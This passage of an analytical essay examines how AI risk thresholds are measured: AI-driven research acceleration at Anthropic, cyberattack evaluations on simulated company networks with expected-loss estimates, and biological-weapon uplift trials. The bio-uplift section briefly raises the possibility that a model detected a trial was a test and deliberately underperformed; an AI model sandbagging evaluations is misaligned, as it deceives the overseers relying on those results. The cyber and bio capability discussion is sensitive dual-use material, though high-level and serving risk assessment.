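A low score on tests of autonomous research isn't reassuring either. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that companies can speed up their researchers more easily than automate whole research projects, so these tests are a poor guide to how fast a company's research is accelerating. The title slightly overstates this, since a model that could do all the research alone would certainly matter for acceleration. But models that fail at complete projects may still handle most of the steps.

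Anthropic states in its rule that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Experiments need computing power as well as people, and new improvements may be harder to find than old ones. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore propose tracking automation and its effects with several measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also want to know whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, which the slope of a capability index can't show.

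### Anthropic's figures for itself

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" included working under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible because, even if that 26% had taken no time, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times from that work. The total could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

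Anthropic's earlier evidence was much weaker. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this evidence. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so employees who thought it 1% likely and 45% likely would have given the same answer.

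Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this largely on other evidence, including months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

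METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large acceleration. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR recommended watching earlier signs, such as how efficiently algorithms use computing power and how much a company spends on each input to research. Its guidance for risk assessments now treats acceleration inside a developer as a separate question, alongside whether the developer's agents are aligned and whether they could get away with serious harm.

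Measuring individual employees' productivity doesn't settle the matter, because the estimates can err in both directions. METR found that its randomised trials probably understated the benefit of AI, because some developers withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 (METR, 2026). Self-reports probably overstate the benefit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

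METR gave these answers very little weight. But even if they were accurate, the company as a whole might be moving only modestly faster. Suppose half of a project's time is spent on employees' work and half on waiting for computers. Making the employees six times as fast would make the project 1.7 times as fast. Making them 12 times as fast would raise that only to 1.85.

### METR's investigation

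The most direct evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capability index reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks for the assessment. According to Infobae, METR's overall judgement is that the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The whole range is below the common floor, but it includes Anthropic's factor of two.

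Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up, since a company can also speed up progress by buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. If that means 80% of the increase above the old pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

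How much the cause of faster progress matters depends on the danger. If the danger is that defenders can't keep up with new models, it is the same whether the speedup came from more chips or from automated research. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a faster pace may justify safeguards whatever its cause. But if the danger is that better AI will build better AI ever more quickly, the cause is essential, because more chips can speed up progress without starting that loop.

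Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, though Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" it. The threshold's wording gives Cotra's reading some support, because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, and automation need only be a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.9 and rising might therefore be enough.

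The best reason to doubt the estimate of 1.9 is the baseline METR used. The July 2026 version of the rule compares present progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, but progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period. If the proper baseline were 20% faster, the estimate would fall to about 1.6.

### Late and private measurements

A slope threshold is backward-looking. By the time anyone can confirm three months of progress at five times the normal speed, a company has already made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress. Anterola and colleagues point out that the model that completes this jump wasn't available to help produce it, so progress may speed up again once researchers start using that model. They consider this a reason for every company to accept the floor, because a company that crosses it has shown a real acceleration.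 It is also a reason for anyone who needs time to prepare to act at a lower multiple.

Release dates add further delay. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Anterola and colleagues note that a company could postpone a release to avoid crossing the threshold. Zvi lists three estimates for Anthropic: at least 1.5 in the technical documentation for Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and then 1.9 from METR. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer internal models. Three of these had finished training between July and October, so an outsider using public scores would have been measuring an older and slower period.

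An outside verdict on whether AI models have crossed a threshold can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but was published almost four months later, on 5 November. It agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also says that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

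Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's redactions to METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is a difficulty for this kind of threshold, because evidence that AI caused an acceleration may also show others how to produce one. An auditor with full access could reduce the problem, but the public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement.

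### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Under the speed-up formula, progress could compound if each new model automated another tenth of the work, because later models would bring much larger gains than earlier ones. Raising the automated share from 50% to 60% lifts the maximum speed-up from 2x to 2.5x, while raising it from 80% to 90% lifts it from 5x to 10x.

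But the next tenth may be harder to automate than the last. Models are weakest at strategic judgement, and faster researchers may spend more time waiting for computing power. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. However, METR isn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

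## Cyberattack capability: from test scores to expected losses

Criminals already attack companies and individuals millions of times a year, so researchers can start from real losses when they estimate how much harm a more capable AI model would add. They have no comparable data for automated AI research. Cybersecurity is therefore a good test of whether a model's test scores can be used to estimate expected harm.

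### How fast the scores have risen

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures time horizons for cyberattack skills much as METR does for software. Each task requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then calculates the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

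In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, for models since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then came out far above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, models would have reached eight hours roughly at the end of 2028 at the first rate and in late summer 2027 at the second. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to measure a time horizon precisely, and AISI doesn't know whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

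The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. This common check shows only that no one model determined the past trend, and the trend still failed within months.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but an attacker has no reason to observe it. In AISI's tests with larger budgets, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. A predicted date for models' cyber skills to cross a danger threshold therefore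 means little unless the forecaster states how much computing the attacker can afford.

AISI writes that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these abilities would work against defended systems.

### A complete attack on a simulated company

Because short tasks test one skill at a time and a real attack combines dozens of steps, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to take over by completing 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. On average, GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 and Opus 4.6 completed 16, and none of them ever finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

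AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had previously completed that simulation, which includes industrial control equipment.

With only ten attempts, a gap as large as three against six would turn up in about a quarter of such comparisons even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had got stuck there. It also means that a developer can cross a threshold between releases, without changing the model's name.

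The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is watching for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

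This could make a large difference over 32 steps. If defenders had a 1% chance of noticing and stopping the model at each step, a 60% completion rate would fall to 43%. At 5%, it would fall to 12%. Nobody has published the real figure for this network. AISI is building simulations with active defenders to find out how models cope with them.

The computing budget has the opposite effect. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and expects models to do better with more. According to research that Anterola and colleagues cite, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on this simulation by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The six-in-ten figure may therefore be too low for a well-funded attacker, though it may still be too high if the target is careful.

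### Asking experts what a score is worth to an attacker

Turning test scores into expected losses requires estimating how attackers would use the abilities that a test measures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six-step method of its companion paper to nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it estimates how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

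They used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. As in the companion paper, experts estimated each quantity for attackers using AI at each of five levels of benchmark difficulty. One scenario has ten such quantities, so each expert makes 50 estimates for it.

The researchers approached 43 experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

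With the best AI of October 2025, the expected yearly loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Email fraud by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Expected losses were higher still with a future AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from more attackers, while in others it came mostly from attacks being more successful or more damaging. Skilled attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones.

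They also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move up to larger victims. They found little sign of this in ransomware, where the number of gangs attacking large companies hardly grew. The number of attackers targeting large infrastructure sites grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but fewer of the additional successful attacks were against large sites.

In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce losses. The simulated experts gave a reason, which was that AI tools can mislead attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction comes from the way the researchers turned estimates into averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a distribution with this mean:

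mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Suppose that without AI the most likely number of attackers is 100, with limits of 50 and 1,000. The mean is 242. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 110, with limits of 90 and 150. The mean falls to 113, so the expected loss falls by about half even though the expert thinks AI attracts more attackers. The researchers noticed that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which lowers the mean in this way.

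Both human experts and experts simulated by Claude made estimates for the small-company scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times as high as Claude's. The figures for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

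The human estimates have problems too. For quantities with no upper limit, the experts disagreed more as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Disagreement about harder tasks is a particular problem for setting thresholds, because thresholds for future models will usually be at that level of difficulty.

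The benchmarks also fit some attacks badly. Neither measures how well a model deceives people, although email fraud had the largest increase. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models now solve about 93% of Cybench, and they rejected it as an indicator because that leaves little room to measure further improvement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that other experts can identify which estimates they dispute.

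### Sixty-eight billion dollars a year

Anterola and colleagues go further and estimate a total for the whole world. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack and calculate the loss that AI adds to each:

added loss = q × N × P × H

N is the number of attempts per year without AI, and q is the number AI adds, as a share of N. P is the chance that an added attempt succeeds, and H is the loss from a success. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and that AI adds 10%, or 5,000 more. If 60% of those succeed and each success costs the victim $4 million, the added loss is $12 billion.

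The sum over all ten types is $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone can use through a public service.

| Type of attack | Yearly loss without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill attacks, such as phishing and email fraud | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled criminals against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including those by states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |

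Low-skill attacks make up 73% of the added loss. Results on the simulated company network affect only the second row, where the researchers use Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts as the chance of success. If a model never completed the simulation, the total would be about $49.9 billion. With two completions in ten, it would be $55.9 billion.

The calculation has a serious weakness as a basis for setting a threshold, because the test meant to indicate danger accounts for only about a quarter of the estimated harm. The rest comes from an assumption that AI adds between 10% and 20% more low-skill attacks, and that assumption isn't connected to any test score.

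Almost none of the calculated loss comes from the disasters that most safety frameworks are meant to prevent. For attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole nations, the researchers assume that AI adds 2% more attempts and that at most one in 500 of these succeeds. The combined added loss is about $10 million a year. They don't assume that a model like Mythos Preview would help states much, because such operations need long-term stealth and access to rare targets. That may be right, but readers can't use the $67.9 billion figure to judge the risk of catastrophe.

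### How far the total can move

The starting figure for the cost of cybercrime is $500 billion a year, from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's survey of earlier estimates. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes what companies spend on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims in the United States reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims never report. All the results are proportional to the starting figure, so its confidence interval alone puts the added loss between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion.

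The researchers then chose the number of attempts, the success rates and the losses for each type of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. Some of the resulting figures look odd. They imply 1.2 successful national-scale attacks a year at $10 billion each, as much as NotPetya's estimated damage in 2017, and six successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure at $3 billion each. The researchers call all these values illustrative and want to replace them with independent data, such as insurance claims and records of ransom payments.

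The loss estimates leave out any benefit from defenders using AI. Reducing the added loss from low-skill attacks by 25%, 50% and 75% lowers the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion, respectively. Even if defenders prevented all of that added loss, $18.25 billion would remain. But this calculation assumes that AI does nothing to protect large companies against skilled criminals, who account for nearly all of the remainder.

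The calculation also omits the extra damage that criminals who were already active could do with the same model, so the total is too low. If their success rates rose to the levels that the researchers assume for the attempts AI adds in the first two rows of the table, existing ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, would succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%. That change alone would cost another $20 billion a year. Across both rows, the extra loss would be $96.5 billion, and the total would more than double to about $164 billion.

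The 60% figure is itself doubtful. The researchers also estimated the same quantity by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the figure they use. They don't resolve the discrepancy. The stage-by-stage estimate takes most of its values from a different scenario, ransomware against small companies, while the 60% comes from a network with no defenders.

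Anterola and colleagues base their main conclusion on a comparison that is less sensitive to all this. They find that the added loss from public access exceeds $1 billion, the damage that counts as catastrophic under California's Senate Bill 53, for every starting figure they try. This is true, but a small increase in cybercrime is enough to exceed that amount. One billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so any widely available tool that raised cybercrime losses by more than a fifth of a percent would exceed it. The law's figure also applies to a single incident, while the researchers add up a year of mostly small ones. They acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference.

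The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model.

| Release condition | Added loss per year |
|---|---|
| Openly published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | under $0.01 billion |

These enormous differences come from multipliers that the researchers chose without a source. For published weights, they doubled the loss from a public service. For vetted access, they assumed that a low-skill criminal's exposure to the model falls to a thousandth of its public level. If total exposure under vetting were just over three times as high as they assume, the loss would pass $1 billion. To settle this, an auditor would need to know how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get around the safeguards,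 and how easily someone could steal an account or the model itself. The researchers suggest an audit target of cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public level through safeguards.

Restricting one model also helps for only a limited time if others catch up. AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the best closed models by four months on its short cyber tasks and by seven months on its simulated networks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the seven-month gap persisted, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's first results on the simulated network in about November 2026.

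### A threshold of one success

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold for all companies. A model crosses it when the lower end of a confidence interval for its completion rate on The Last Ones is above zero. Each attempt is allowed 100 million tokens, and the number of attempts is fixed in advance. The confidence interval is meant to prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the result.

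They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from exact probabilities instead of an approximation. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the completion rate at which a model would do at least as well as it did only 2.5% of the time. After one success in n attempts, the lower end p satisfies:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

For ten attempts p is 0.25%, and for a thousand it is 0.0025%. One success is always enough to keep p above zero, however many other attempts fail, because a model with a true completion rate of zero would never succeed. The interval therefore gives no protection against a lucky attempt.

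Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. A model that completes the attack 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Fixing the number in advance prevents a company from ending the test early, before the model succeeds, but a company that hopes to stay below the threshold can still choose a small number.

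A rule that guarded against luck would require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed a stated rate, such as 5%. With ten attempts, a model would need three successes, which put the lower end at 6.7%, since two put it at 2.5%. Both versions of Mythos Preview would cross this threshold. GPT-5.5 would cross it with the three completions that AISI reports, but not with the two that Anterola and colleagues list from OpenAI's documentation.

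Anterola and colleagues considered a rate of 5% but rejected it because somebody would have to defend the choice of number. They prefer zero because no model before 2026 had completed the simulation, so the first completions seemed to mark a real change in what AI could do. But steady progress can produce the same pattern. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a model's results on them are independent. If its success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, its completion rate rises from 3% to 52%. The average number of steps completed rose much more evenly, from 11 to 16 to 22 over three generations of Claude.

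The absence of completions is also weak grounds for reassurance. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts, as having a completion rate below 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for zero successes in ten attempts extends to 31%. An evaluator would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end below 5%. AISI made only five attempts with the full budget for Opus 4.5.

The researchers say their threshold would stand even if someone revised the loss figures. The problems with the $67.9 billion figure therefore don't undermine it, but this also means that they did not derive the threshold from expected harm. It is best understood as a signal for a company to investigate further. One success may be a sensible trigger for that purpose, since missing a real danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

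They would add higher thresholds for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that break into hardened targets without help. AI has arguably passed the first for open-source software, where one team's automated agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's description of its High level, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

### OpenAI's expectation of December 2025

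Before any model had completed the simulated attack, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on security puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue this trend, so it said it would plan "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability".

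According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models’ Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*, OpenAI used "High" for models that could create working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the systems' makers, or that could meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. OpenAI gave no date or probability. The headline of Axios's *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented OpenAI's planning assumption as a prediction.

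Eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High, which the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, less than seven months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, *Path to Astra* named Astra OpenAI's first model at that level.

The December statement was a good reason to prepare, because a company that had waited for proof would have lost those eight weeks. It is much weaker as evidence that anyone can forecast when a model will cross a threshold. OpenAI decided for itself when its models had reached each level, and a precautionary High rating means only that it could not rule out that a model had reached that level. Nobody could have predicted a date from the puzzle scores either, because OpenAI had not said which score corresponded to High.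 The scores were also close to their limit. They had risen 49 percentage points between August and November, to 76%, and could not rise by that much again.

Some people doubt that these levels mean much in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and limited some of its abilities to vetted users, so the launch did not test what would happen without those restrictions.

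The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence about the $67.9 billion estimate, which consists mostly of small thefts. Worldwide losses could rise by that amount, or 14%, without anyone noticing, because nobody knows the total to within a factor of several. Records of particular crimes would be a better test. If Anterola and colleagues are right, unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would raise yearly losses from phishing and stolen accounts by 24%, and losses from ransomware attacks on large companies by 12%.

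## Biological weapons: high test scores and hands-on steps

Unlike cybercrime, biological weapons have no record of real losses from which to estimate harm. Anterola and colleagues put the modern rate of successful, sophisticated attacks at effectively zero, so nobody has observed how often attackers would try, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. Estimates depend on expert judgement, written tests and a few trials with volunteers, and the results conflict. By April 2025, an AI model had outscored nearly all specialists on written virology questions. But in the largest laboratory trial, which began two months later, novices with AI finished the work about as rarely as novices without it.

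### What the virology test measures

The written questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped create. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. The test covers practical virology, especially what to do when an experiment goes wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the documentation for an AI model, gives results for only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no image. Experts scored 21.1% on those.

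The scoring explains much of this low figure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which each question lists four to ten statements and a respondent must pick out all the correct ones. (In silico means on a computer.) Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets only about 22% of five-statement questions right, if the judgements are independent.

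Anterola and colleagues list scores of about 30% for GPT-4o in August 2024, 41% for GPT-5 a year later and 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, compared with about 22% for experts. In the five-statement example, going from 22% to 52% means judging 88% of the statements correctly instead of 74%, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than the rise in scores. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

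### A risk estimate tied to a score

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test by early 2026. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that increase means 1,200 more expected deaths in 2028.

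Most of the experts expected models to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that in April 2025 o3 could already match a group of top-performing virologists. Models therefore reached this capability about five years earlier than most participants had expected.

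This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. An expert who expects the score in 2035, and is asked to imagine it in early 2026, will probably imagine that AI has advanced faster in every way, including in the laboratory. The 1.5% is an estimate for that scenario, but o3 reached the score without the other advances.

A later survey supports this reading. After the o3 result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a similar disaster was in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, which shows no sign of a fivefold rise. The comparison is rough, because the panel was different and the definition also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The middle half of the answers also spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

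If AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce a living influenza virus, the first panel's median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. That is slightly lower than their estimate for a high score on a written test, which is odd because the ability to make a virus is much closer to the harm. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of broader abilities, or perhaps nobody can reliably distinguish such small probabilities. With safeguards against misuse of the models and a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, the 1.25% fell to 0.4%, so the experts thought these protections could offset most of the added risk.

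### Better plans and better answers

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model's help, so it is more direct evidence about the threat than a test of the model alone. Early trials found little uplift. In a 2024 RAND study, teams with a language model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the available studies as nascent and often speculative.

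Anthropic later ran trials in which experts wrote laboratory plans with or without its models. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as plans written without a model, and for Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning signal. A straight line through the two results would have put Opus 4.6 just above 2 in February 2026, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and participants who used it made more critical errors.

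These results are too imprecise to support a trend. The samples were small, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the ratios were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be noise. If the comparison group had scored 1.5% lower in the Opus 4.5 trial, the ratio would have reached 2. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that the trial was a test and deliberately underperformed.

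The ratio also depends on the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's separate trial on planning how to acquire a weapon gave ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Opus 4 was therefore above a twofold threshold in this trial but below it in the other. It was also far below the fivefold threshold Anthropic had set for the acquisition trial.

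A plan with one fatal mistake also scores higher when the rest of it improves, but it is no more likely to succeed. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, its assessors found no single plan that was both greatly improved and likely to succeed.

Novices gained more on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 of them problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Participants who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where the comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But only ten people did the tasks in six of the eight sets, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used the models.

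The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. This suggests that the novices used the models badly, but it also shows that a person who understands nothing can get full marks on a written task by copying down a correct answer, whereas in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the work.

### The trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of that. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Participants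 received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose suitable materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. Because so few people succeeded, the results are compatible with AI reducing the completion rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's.

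The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of participants who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, but good evidence that most novices fail with or without it.

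The partial results look somewhat better for AI. Growing cells was the most commonly completed core task, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Those who succeeded in the AI group also did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they also combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both no effect and the twofold ratio that Anthropic treats as a warning signal.

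*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts these results with the 4.16-fold gain on computer tasks and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. This seems likely, but the ratios aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different tasks and measures.

Most forecasters had expected higher completion rates in the laboratory trial. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%. After learning the results, 26 of 65 respondents lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

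Experts expected models to take years longer than they did to match top virologists on tests, but they also expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Someone who predicted the test scores correctly could therefore still have been badly wrong about laboratory work.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Hong and colleagues found evidence that novices fail both because they lack hands-on practice and because models give them wrong answers. A model with better answers may help a lot with the second problem but may not help much with the first. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely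 to ask for the right ones.

The wording of the questions may matter too. Experts wrote the virology test's questions in technical language, but a novice may not know that anything has gone wrong, how to describe it, or whether the model's reply makes sense.

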